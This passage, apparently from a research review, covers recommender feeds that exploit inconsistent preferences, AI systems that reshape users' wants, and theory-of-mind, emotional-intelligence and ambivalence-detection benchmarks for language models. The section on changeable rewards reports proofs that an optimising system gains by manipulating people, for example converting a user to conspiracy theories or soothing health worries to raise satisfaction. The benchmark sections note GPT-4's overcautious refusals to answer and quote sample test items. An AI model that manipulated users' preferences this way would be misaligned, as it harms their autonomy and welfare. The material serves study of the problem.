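The platform observes only the third row, so the feeds look equally good. Even years of data on session lengths would not distinguish them, because the second feed swaps the first feed's values of p and q, and session length depends on both in the same way. Visits of any given length would therefore be equally common on the two feeds.

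In the model, system 2 correctly foresees how a visit will go on average, so Ruth would never open the feed if she expected a loss. Expected benefit therefore can't fall below zero for anyone who visits by choice. The −5.4 in the second column describes a visit that she didn't choose in this way, perhaps because a friend sent her a clip that led into the feed, or because she misjudged how much she would lose. The paper begins with experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some of them seemed happier. The model can explain the first result, since a platform that had pushed its users' benefit down to zero would produce it. The second suggests that some users misjudge their visits or go out of habit, which the basic model doesn't include.

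Foresight can also make a user quit suddenly after engagement has risen steadily. Suppose the developers start with the practical feed at a moreishness of zero and steadily raise it. Engagement climbs from 8 videos to 14.4, while Ruth's benefit falls from 6.4 to zero. Just past that point she goes "cold turkey" and deletes the app, although every test until then had shown higher engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the highest engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

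Moreishness can still be worth having if more gripping videos are also better. Suppose v rises by 0.05 whenever p rises by 0.1. Ruth's benefit then grows from 6.4 to 7.4 by the time p reaches 0.5, but is back at 6.4 when p is 0.75. Engagement rises throughout, so it stops being a good guide to her benefit once that benefit starts to fall.

In general, when the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value. A long series of instructional videos fits the second case when one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

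The case of the long instructional series requires no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also finds a gap between engagement and benefit, using a model without inconsistent preferences, which it leaves to later work. An unsatisfying feed therefore doesn't prove that its users have conflicting wants. The paper also finds that a recommendation method that took users' benefit into account raised that benefit substantially and lost only a minuscule amount of engagement.

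Since moreishness, span and value are all hidden, the model can fit almost any average session length, and only other kinds of evidence could refute it. It predicts that Ruth will be less satisfied after longer visits to the quarrels feed, and that a suggested break will cut her viewing sharply on that feed but make little difference on the practical one. This is because a break lets system 2 end the visit, which it does only if staying is no longer worthwhile. If breaks changed nothing on feeds whose users said they had stayed too long, the two-part account of a visit would be hard to defend. Kleinberg and colleagues propose surveys and breaks as ways for a platform to find out what kind of content it has, but their paper is theoretical and tests neither.

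Ruth could also try to correct the feed by refusing the videos she regrets. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates what this takes when system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to stay. Suppose a quarrel holds Ruth for ten minutes and a practical video for four. She must refuse more than 60% of the quarrels before the algorithm gains more by offering practical videos. With each refusal she gives up whatever small enjoyment the quarrel would have brought, so the effort is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Users who don't look far enough ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces the foresight they need.

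### Inferring the state of mind behind a click

The same difficulty arises well beyond video feeds. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use that name for any task in which developers need to know a mental state, such as what a person prefers or what an expert believes, but have data only on behaviour. Predicting clicks is a different task, and getting better at it may not help. They compare the situation to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long sound takes to return, and the crew can turn those times into distances because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Developers need a similar theory to infer mental states from clicks, but they easily overlook this because a click's meaning seems obvious.

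Programs that read x-rays have the problem too. Developers usually train them on radiologists' diagnoses, and radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. No program appears to allow for this fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. A program that matched all of the radiologists' diagnoses would also repeat the mistakes they made when tired.

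The paper's most direct evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. In the United States, the news feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race, even after the auditors allowed for how much the user was interested in the content. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower in the feeds of Hindu users. When asked directly, however, users valued the posts of both groups equally. The auditors did not find this pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more deliberately. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This evidence is consistent with the news feed having learned from automatic choices, but doesn't prove it, because the two Facebook tools differ in more than how carefully people use them.

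As a remedy, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of people what they want on reflection, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying that relation to the much larger record of clicks. They imagine a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. If a survey showed that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating crisps and 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, the pantry could treat the two groups differently. Balancing several behavioural measures would not achieve this, since what matters may be missing from all of them. The inference does not have to be perfect. Search engines improved once researchers had used eye-tracking to measure how much a result's place near the top makes people click on it.

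A crew can check a sonar reading against a known object, but nobody can check a reading of Ruth's preferences that way. The paper defines "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and it concedes that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. The definition is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable, and it favours what Ruth plans on Tuesday over what she buys on Friday. A developer who accepts it can test the argument on any particular product. If users' considered answers matched the ranking that clicks already produce, prediction would be enough.

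### Systems that change what people want

So far Ruth's underlying wants have stayed fixed while she uses the app. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. It starts from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning. This model consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and one fixed reward function.

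A *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, to a standard Markov decision process. θ covers everything about her that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can change both the outside situation and θ, so what the system does today can affect how she judges its actions tomorrow.

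The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. In each round, a system can leave him alone or show him one. He starts out giving the system 10 points for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him a conspiracy theory. But seeing just one turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for each further theory and −100 for being left alone. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his former self. The table gives the totals over three rounds, as scored by each version of Bob.

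| Whose wants count | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is in each round | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

A reasonable person could defend any of these rows. Judging by initial wants seems to protect Bob from manipulation, judging by current wants respects the person living through each moment, and judging by final wants gives him the benefit of hindsight. But the first row favours leaving him alone, while the other two favour converting him.

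Developers already make this choice when they pick a training method, mostly without stating it. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over a long period resembles the middle row, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Post-training on people's ratings resembles the bottom row, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Learning a person's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them is close to the top row.

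The top row is less safe than it looks. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he ever recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Optimising for a person's initial wants can also lead to a life they later hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and becoming one makes him miserable. A system optimising for his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

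Under the middle row, the system gains by making Bob easier to satisfy. It accepts one bad round so that Bob will then award 100 points a round instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for the simple case of an irreversible change from one set of wants to another. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. In another of their examples, an assistant has instructions to keep a woman called Alice off unhealthy food. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits, and by the end she really is satisfied.

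They say that a system influences a person if her wants develop differently from how they would have without its actions, and that it has an *incentive* to influence her if every best policy does so. These definitions make the idea of an optimisable unit precise. In the engagement model, the platform adjusts the videos to get more viewing time from Ruth. Here the system can also adjust her wants, just as it adjusts the videos, and it will do so whenever that raises the total. Bob's objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist counts as a loss of 100 points, which later rounds offset.

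Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives, but no horizon rules out every kind of influence. Under the middle row, converting Bob isn't worth the initial loss if the system plans only one or two rounds ahead. But short-sighted systems have an incentive to use clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

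We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her sofa, but is glad of the nudges once she is up and energetic. Her points are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudges and disapprove of the conspiracy theories, so their reasons must come from something outside the model. The reminder Ruth resents could be like Diana's nudges or like Bob's conspiracy theories.

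The most cautious of the eight objectives the paper compares allows a policy only if every version of the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, the only option left is doing nothing. An app that followed this rule could teach Ruth breathing exercises if none of her selves objected, but it would have to drop the Friday reminder.

These conclusions hold even though the model assumes the system fully knows what each version of a person wants, which no real system does. They depend on adding up points from different versions of Bob as if all of them used the same scale, and many philosophers and economists doubt that this makes sense. They also require a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a feed that has to show something. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it does. No data could overturn the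 proofs, but data could show that they don't matter for a given product, either because its users' wants drift in the same way with and without it or because the changed wants are no easier to satisfy.

### Replacing clicks with surveys

Asking people what they want may work better than counting their clicks. In an audit of Twitter, users were more satisfied with political posts chosen by stated preference than by engagement. But stated preferences are unreliable too. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give each film or video two scores for each person, *enrichment* for its lasting value to her and *temptation* for its immediate pull. Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it afterwards, though they assume that enrichment counts for more in the rating. Suppose enrichment makes up 70% of Ruth's ratings and temptation 30%. She then gives 4.4 to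 a film that scores 2 for enrichment and 10 for temptation, and 4.1 to one that scores 5 for enrichment and 2 for temptation. A system that relied on her ratings would still recommend the less enriching film.

Knowing exactly what enriches a person would not be enough either, because people don't always watch what they value. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first rental from a postal DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. Their method weighs how enriching an item is against the chance that the person will choose it over other activities. It may be best to recommend nothing to a student who is putting off revision. In simulations and on a large set of film ratings, the method did better than ignoring temptation or recommending purely by enrichment. It compares ratings with choices, so it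 needs people to rate more thoughtfully than they choose. The remedy in *The Inversion Problem* has a similar weakness, since a system that uses surveys to interpret clicks inherits any flaws in the surveys.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which version of a person's stated moral preferences an AI system should follow when they shift over time. A shift arguably deserves to count if it reflects a well-formed view, but not if it arose because the person stopped considering some of the information. Telling the two apart requires knowing why the person's answers changed, which the answers alone don't reveal.

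Frequent surveys would not solve this if the system has caused the change. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining on fresh answers may not free a person from lock-in, because Bob the believer will ask for more conspiracy theories. *Constructive Alignment* concludes more generally that an objective based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they ask for. If Ruth's app spent a year soothing her worries and she then reported that she was happy to smoke on Fridays, her answer might be sincere, and the app would get a perfect score on the survey.

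## Written tests of social understanding

A written test of social understanding gives a language model a complete short story about a person, followed by a question with a predetermined answer. Psychologists devised many of these tests for children and psychiatric patients, and AI researchers adopted them because a language model can read them unchanged. They measure whether a model can work out what a character believes, wants or feels from a written account. This is much easier than detecting Ruth's conflict from her receipts, because her app has only fragments of her week.

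### How a test is built and scored

A *faux pas* is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know a relevant fact. An invented test item might read: "On Monday Ruth started wearing a nicotine patch. At lunch on Wednesday her colleague Owen told the table that people who need patches have no willpower. Ruth asked whether anyone wanted coffee." Four questions follow.

| Question | Keyed answer | What it checks |
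|---|---|---|
| Did anyone say something they should not have said? | Yes | Whether the reader noticed the offence |
| What was it? | That people who need patches have no willpower | Whether the reader found the right remark |
| What did Ruth start wearing on Monday? | A nicotine patch | Whether the reader followed the story |
| Did Owen know that Ruth was wearing a patch? | No | Whether the reader worked out what Owen knew |

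The last question matters most for the score. To answer it, a reader has to infer that Ruth would feel insulted and that Owen probably wouldn't have said this in front of her if he had known. The story states neither, and Owen might have noticed the patch and meant to be cruel. The answer key treats the more likely reading as correct, so a reader who replies "the story doesn't say" gets no credit, even though that is literally true.

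Other tests ask the test-taker to choose an answer or rank possible replies from best to worst. The format affects what a score means, because guessing scores 50% on average on a yes-or-no question and 25% with four options, but only 17% when the test-taker must put three replies in exactly the right order. Some answer keys come from a psychological theory of emotion, some from a panel of experts, and some from agreement among people who read the items beforehand.

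### GPT-4 and the faux pas test

The best-known comparison with people is now dated, because it tested models from 2023. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and to Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download. Besides faux pas, the tests covered false beliefs (such as where a man will look for something that was moved while he was out), irony, hints, and *strange stories*, in which characters, for example, lie or bluff. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats. About 50 people took each test, and follow-up experiments brought the human sample to 1,907.

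Both people and models made almost no mistakes about false beliefs. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but clearly lower on faux pas. GPT-3.5 got nearly every faux pas item wrong. Llama 2, otherwise the weakest of the three models, scored higher than people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in 14 of its 15 sessions.

When GPT-4 made mistakes, it still recognised that the remark would hurt and sometimes explained why. But when the researchers asked whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, both GPT models usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 answers stated that the speaker did know. The models might have been unable to infer what the speaker knew, been unable to decide which of several possibilities was most likely, or identified the most likely one but not given it as their answer.

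To find out, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered every item correctly. But the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also have scored 100%. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. The remark suggested that the speaker knew the fact, suggested that they didn't, or gave no clue either way. The answers of GPT-4 and 900 new human participants changed with the version. Llama 2 gave much the same answers whether the story implied knowledge or offered no clue, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its perfect score on the original test is therefore weak evidence that it understood the stories.

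This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the likelier answer. Strachan and colleagues suggest that it was reluctant to give that answer because OpenAI's training against made-up facts had made it overcautious, but they could not inspect that training. Some of the caution remained under the new wording. When the story implied that the speaker knew, GPT-4 still declined to choose in 17 of 90 answers, while people declined in none of 298. When the story gave no clue, GPT-4 declined in 47% of answers and people declined in 9%. Declining was arguably the better answer to those stories, although it would score lower on a test that rewards choosing.

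### From naming a mental state to using it

Readers who know what a character is thinking can usually predict what the character will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can too, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a sealed can of crisps contains mould, and a shopper called Mary takes it to the till. The researchers ask whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after revealing that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question. The table shows scores for some of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which was added in a later version of the paper.

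| Model | What does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The lowest scores are far below chance, so these models were not guessing. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that characters like Mary didn't know the hidden fact, but it usually judged them as though they did. Telling it to think step by step helped only somewhat. In one story, a neighbour sees a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, without addressing how the neighbour could know about it.

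Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knew helped more than a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, which made little difference. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judging it. GPT-4o improved to 83% on prediction but reached only 42% on judgement.

Some of the failures on the last question may come from the word "reasonable", since a model could interpret the question as asking whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. But scores also fell on the question about what Mary will do, which doesn't have this ambiguity. GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both questions, so the problem didn't simply fade as models improved. An app with this weakness might correctly state that Ruth's friends don't know she is trying to quit smoking, and then predict that they will avoid offering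 her a cigarette.

### Tests of emotional intelligence

*Emotional intelligence* tests ask about feelings and how to deal with them. For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025: OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot 365 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, and all six scored well above the 56% average of the people in the studies that first validated the tests.

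For a different purpose, the researchers also gave the tests to 467 new participants, who did somewhat better. The last column of the table shows their scores. They took shortened versions of the tests in the first and third rows.

| What the test asks | Models | People, original studies | People, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which emotion would this person feel? | 78% | 60% | 63% |
| Which two emotions is this person feeling? | 85% | 67% | 68% |
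| What would be the most effective thing to do? | 78% | 52% | 69% |
| What would you think, if this happened to you at work? | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| What would you do about a colleague's feelings? | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| Average | 81% | 56% | 62% |

The gap between models and the original human samples is widest in the two workplace tests, at 30 points each. These tests ask people what they *would* think or do, but mark the answer against what they *should* think or do. In one example, a boss criticises an employee who has just finished an important project. Test-takers can gain marks for saying they would remember a client's praise, and lose them for saying they would decide that the boss is always unfair. Somebody who knows the wiser response but admits that she would brood scores badly, so the test treats honesty about the gap between intention and behaviour as a lack of skill. A language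 model has no experience of office work to report, and its instructions were to choose the correct option. The comparison may therefore set the models' knowledge of good advice against people's accounts of their own habits. In the fourth row, choosing two of the four options at random would earn 50% on average, only slightly less than people scored.

That can't explain the whole difference, because the models also lead in the first three rows, where the question is about somebody else. The test in the second row comes closest to measuring mixed emotions, and the models averaged 85% on it. But each of its stories is at least 100 words long and describes the character's thoughts, expression, bodily sensations and impulses. The two emotions may also come one after the other, or be both pleasant or both unpleasant. In the published example, a woman enjoys a concert by her favourite band, and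 the answers include "happiness and pleasure". A high score shows that a model can match a full description to a pair of emotion words, but not that it would notice Ruth's mixed feelings about a cigarette when she mentions only one of them.

### Scores in 2026

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, with more than 8,500 items in Chinese and English. The strongest models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall, while Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%. Most scores for emotions, desires and non-literal speech, such as sarcasm, fell between 80% and 95%. The average across all models was about 95% for stories where a character has more than one desire.

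Models did much worse on questions about what a character can see or otherwise perceive. Half of them scored about 20% or less, below the 25% expected from guessing, though the human annotators agreed on every answer. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on stories about hidden emotions but only 62% on a simpler task about whether someone who hasn't seen a thing can know about it. Children learn to make that simpler judgment before they understand hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues conclude that models probably imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in text. The results are consistent with that, but the models had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, which may have hurt their scores most on questions about who can see what from where.

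GPT-5.1's high scores also warrant caution because the researchers used it to write most of the stories, and they revised or dropped items when its answers differed from the annotators'. This filter makes the remaining items more likely to suit GPT-5.1.

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 137 items set in everyday Chinese situations. Each participant ranks three possible responses from best to worst and scores on an item only if the whole order matches the experts' order. The table compares five models that were current in April 2026 with 14 educated native speakers of Chinese.

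| | All items | Using emotional information | Cultural norms | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 100% | 75.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 100% | 75.0% | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.7% | 91.7% | 61.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 72.5% | 91.7% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.1% | 94.4% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| People | 70.4% | 82.7% | 71.4% | 51.8% |

Overall, the models averaged about five points more than the people. People scored slightly higher on cultural norms, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They clearly did better only on communication, where the two models with the highest overall scores did worst. In an item about a first meeting, all the people and models chose the same best response, but they disagreed about one of the alternatives, which was to bow at 180 degrees. Among the people, 71% ranked this last, but GPT-5.5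 and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. GPT-5.5's explanation was that the bow expressed politeness, while a human participant objected that nobody would behave like that.

These detailed results rest on few test items. Each of the last three columns covers only 12 items, so one item is worth about eight points. The communication items are split among six skills, with about two items per skill. Claude Opus 4.7 got every item about keeping up a conversation over several turns right, and Qwen3.6 Plus got them all wrong. Qi and colleagues present the communication problem as systematic, partly because each model tended to fail the same items on three separate runs. But they had set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so repeated failures were to be expected. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

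A test is *saturated* when scores are so high that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. By 2023, classic false-belief stories were saturated, and the hints and irony items could no longer show that a model falls short of people. Recent models also score almost perfectly on SimpleToM's question about what a character knows, and two of them have a perfect score on the emotional items in NICE. Average accuracy is between 90% and 100% on most questions across the established task types in CogToM, so Tong and colleagues describe the older tests as close to saturation. SimpleToM's questions about behaviour and judgement, CogToM's perception tasks and the communication items in NICE still separated models when GPT-5 took them.

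### Familiar items and disputed answers

A model may do well on a published test because the test, or hundreds of stories like it, was in its training data. Strachan and colleagues checked for this by writing new items with the same logic as the old ones but different characters and details. GPT-4 did about equally well on both sets. Only GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas items, and it had scored so badly on the old ones that memory can hardly have helped it. This rules out simple recall as the main explanation for GPT-4's scores, but not familiarity with the type of story.

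One way to test for that kind of familiarity is to make a small change that alters the answer. In a false-belief story, for example, the box that hides the object can be made transparent, so the person who returns can see inside. GPT models often failed on such changes, and many researchers took this as proof that the models had learned a script. But when Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, the people also failed on half of the alterations. A model's failure on an altered story is therefore weak evidence that it lacks something people have. Results from Gu and colleagues are a subtler sign that familiarity matters. On questions of judgement, three leading models did better with stories about misleading containers, which resemble a well-known test for children, than with stories in most other settings.

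Using the majority's answer as the answer key creates a separate problem. Suppose 100 people read about Ruth's Friday cigarette, and 60 say that she mainly feels relief while 40 say guilt. If the correct answer is set as "relief", the human average is 60%, and a model that always answers "relief" scores 100%. Predicting the majority's answer is useful, but it doesn't show that the model understands Ruth better than people do, because Ruth herself might have answered "guilt".

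Disagreement of this kind is common in the tests described here. In NICE, people matched the experts' full ranking only 70% of the time, and 52% of the time on communication. In the follow-up to the faux pas test, when a story was written to contain an offence, people answered about 16% of the time that nobody had said anything offensive. Where a model outscores people on such items, its answers match the test writers' answers more often than ordinary readers' answers do. That may reflect better judgement, but it may also reflect training on the psychology from which the writers took their answers. The key to one of the emotional intelligence tests, for example, comes directly from a theory of how situations produce emotions.

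ChatGPT-4 wrote a version of a test about pairs of emotions for Schlegel and colleagues. People chose the answer marked correct 47% of the time, compared with 68% on the original test, and rated the stories as less clear. For several items, hardly anyone chose ChatGPT-4's answer. Those items might be unusually demanding, or the answer key might be wrong. We can't tell which from the scores alone, and a single correct answer is hardest to defend when emotions are mixed.

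Test designers often respond by removing disputed items. Gu and colleagues generated 3,600 stories and kept only the 1,147 for which three trained annotators all approved every part. This was sensible for their purpose, because it ensures that a wrong answer about Mary really is wrong. But it also limits the test to people whose behaviour everyone finds easy to interpret. They would probably have removed a story about someone like Ruth, who might or might not buy the packet.

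A fairer test of ambiguous cases could ask a model to estimate how many readers would choose each answer. In the example above, a model that replied "60% relief, 40% guilt" would earn full credit, and one that replied "100% relief" would lose some. This would replace an arbitrary answer key with readers' actual answers. However, it would still measure only what onlookers think. Learning what Ruth feels would require asking her, which is difficult because her own answers change.

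### Describing a mind and adapting to one

Even with a perfect answer key, a written test would leave out most of what a helper has to do. Each item presents a stranger at one moment, in words chosen because they matter. It ends when the reader answers, so the character never reacts, changes her mind or corrects a misunderstanding. In use, a system has to pick out the relevant signs itself, sometimes from a face or a voice, which is a separate problem, and then do something that affects the person. For this reason, Qi and colleagues warn that a good score on their test does not show that a model is safe as a companion for vulnerable people.

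*Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explored this difference with people who build consumer AI products. The researchers held 13 two-hour online design sessions with 26 practitioners in the United States. Each session paired someone from engineering with someone from design or user research. After the researchers explained theory of mind, each pair took one of six invented scenes in which an AI system misreads a person. The pair listed what the person might be thinking and drew a four-frame storyboard of a system that responded better. The researchers then interviewed each pair together about how such a product would fit with their ordinary work. They grouped the storyboard ideas by theme and coded the transcripts.

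The title gives the three qualities that the practitioners' designs shared. *Situated* understanding takes account of the setting and of who else is present. One pair redesigned a kitchen robot that had interrupted a couple's date by grabbing the spatula when the man hesitated over a recipe. Their version chimed quietly and waited for him to ask for help, because his hesitation might have meant that he was stuck or that the couple were sharing a moment.

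*Dynamic* understanding means following a person's state of mind as it changes. In another scene, a boy breaks his mother's favourite china and she shouts that this is why the family can't have nice things. The family's AI assistant takes this literally and cancels the china her husband has ordered for her birthday. One pair suggested that she could be both upset about the loss and angry with herself. They gave the assistant a timer so that it would wait for her to calm down before asking what she wanted, but the written tests above give no credit for waiting.

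*Subjective* understanding depends on knowing the individual. A participant pointed out that one person shouts when angry and another goes quiet, so the same volume can mean different things in different people. The children Mischel and Shoda studied at a summer camp also had individual patterns of behaviour. A written item about a stranger can test only what such behaviour usually means.

The scenes also show that some mistakes are much worse than others. In one, an exhausted man jokes to a companion chatbot that it should kill him now, and the chatbot calls the emergency services. An irony test would deduct one mark for this mistake and one for treating a real threat as a joke, but in a product the first leads to an unwelcome police visit and the second could lead to a death. Two models with the same irony score could therefore differ greatly in safety. Many of the pairs dealt with uncertainty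 by having the system make a suggestion or ask a question before acting.

The study is limited as evidence because it records what a small group of American professionals, half of them from very large organisations, thought a good product would be like. The scenes they were given had been written so that the system fails by overlooking something about the person, so their requests for more context are unsurprising. The researchers also told the pairs to ignore practical constraints while drawing. No users took part, and nobody built or tested the designs. The study can't show that a situated, dynamic and subjective system would understand people better, but it identifies abilities that tests with fixed stories were not designed to measure.

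It also identifies a problem that no written test includes. A story contains all the information the reader needs, but the practitioners' systems had to collect it, and the storyboards used cameras, heart-rate data from watches, health records and old messages. Many participants were uneasy about this, and several doubted that users would accept it. Using the information tactfully was also hard. One pair designed a holiday planner that worked out from a woman's medical information why she was reluctant to go on a trip with friends, and proposed a different plan. They then noticed that the planner couldn't explain the change to the others without either revealing her condition or lying. Ruth's app would have the same problem if it suggested the cinema instead of the bar in a group chat with friends who don't know that she is trying to quit.

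## Detecting ambivalence from face, voice and words

Ruth's sister had to notice the flat voice and lowered eyes herself, whereas a written test would have described them for her. To test whether a program can do the same, researchers need labelled recordings of people who may be ambivalent. González-González and colleagues built the Behavioural Ambivalence/Hesitancy dataset, or BAH, for this purpose, and almost all the results below come from it.

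### The videos and their labels

Between September 2024 and April 2025, 300 adults in nine Canadian provinces recorded themselves on their own computers or phones. An avatar guided each participant through seven questions in random order, any of which they could skip. The questions were meant to draw out neutral, positive, negative, ambivalent, willing, resistant and hesitant answers, but the participants didn't know this. One begins, "Tell us about something you could have done already but haven't done yet". The participants recorded 1,427 videos, which average 27 seconds and total 10.6 hours.

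Three trained experts split the videos, with only one expert labelling each. The expert watched the video once without taking notes, then marked the start and end of each episode of ambivalence or hesitancy and, for some episodes, noted the cues. The experts found such episodes in 778 videos. A typical episode lasts about four seconds, and the episodes fill only 17% of the total running time, so even the videos that contain them mostly show no ambivalence or hesitancy.

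The experts' codebook lists cues in four channels. The experts looked for a shifting gaze or pressed lips in the face, and a shrug or a shake of the head in the body. They listened to the voice for pauses, slowing and words cut short. Language cues include "um", hedges such as "I think", and corrections. The codebook also lists conflicts between channels, such as smiling while describing a worry, or saying yes while shaking one's head. Face and words conflicted most often, in 43% of cases, followed by words and body in 27%. But in many episodes the conflict was only within a single channel, as when somebody says "I want to, but".

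Many cues matter only when they differ from a person's usual manner. Slow speech means little if the person always talks slowly, so in doubtful cases the experts could watch the same person's other videos.

Under the codebook, the label covers undecided people as well as ambivalent ones, because the two states look alike in practice. Ruth, who is ambivalent but not uncertain, would get the same label as someone who can't decide whether to join a gym, so a program trained on these labels can't learn the difference.

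### How far the experts agree

To check the labels, all three experts judged about ten of the same videos. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts could usually tell whether a video contained an episode of hesitation (kappa 0.65), but they were much less consistent about which *frames*, the still images that make up a video, showed it (kappa 0.41). If the shared videos had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, two experts agreed about 83% of the time in both cases. Kappa is lower for frames because most frames are negative, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 72% of frames, compared with 50% of videos.

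### Macro F1

Plain accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers score programs on BAH by *macro F1*. They calculate an F1 score for each of the two answers and take the average:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

In the test data, 19.6% of frames are positive, so a program that answers "no" to every frame gets 804 out of 1,000 right. For the answer "no", it has 804 hits, no misses and 196 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 1,608/1,804 = 0.891. For "yes", it has no hits, so its F1 is 0. Its macro F1, the average of the two, is therefore about 0.446, although its accuracy is 80%.

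The figures are different for whole videos, because 61% of the test videos are positive. Always answering "no" scores 0.283, always answering "yes" scores 0.377, and tossing a coin scores about 0.49, so a score of 0.5 on whole videos is barely better than tossing a coin.

Kappa gives a rough human ceiling for macro F1. If two experts say "yes" equally often, the macro F1 of one judged against the other is (1 + kappa)/2, which is about 0.83 for whole videos and 0.71 for frames. The video estimate is based on ten videos, so one more disagreement would lower it by nearly seven points. A program could also score slightly higher than the experts do against each other if it learned what their judgements have in common and ignored each expert's quirks.

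### Why words beat face and voice

González-González and colleagues trained several fairly standard programs on 195 of the participants and tested them on 75 others. The table gives the macro F1 for different combinations of channels.

| What the program used | Each frame | Whole videos |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.517 | 0.445 |
| Voice | 0.466 | 0.455 |
| Words | 0.550 | 0.559 |
| Voice and words | 0.559 | 0.437 |
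| Face, voice and words | 0.550 | 0.593 |
| Nothing (always "no") | 0.446 | 0.283 |
| Nothing (coin toss) | 0.45 | 0.49 |

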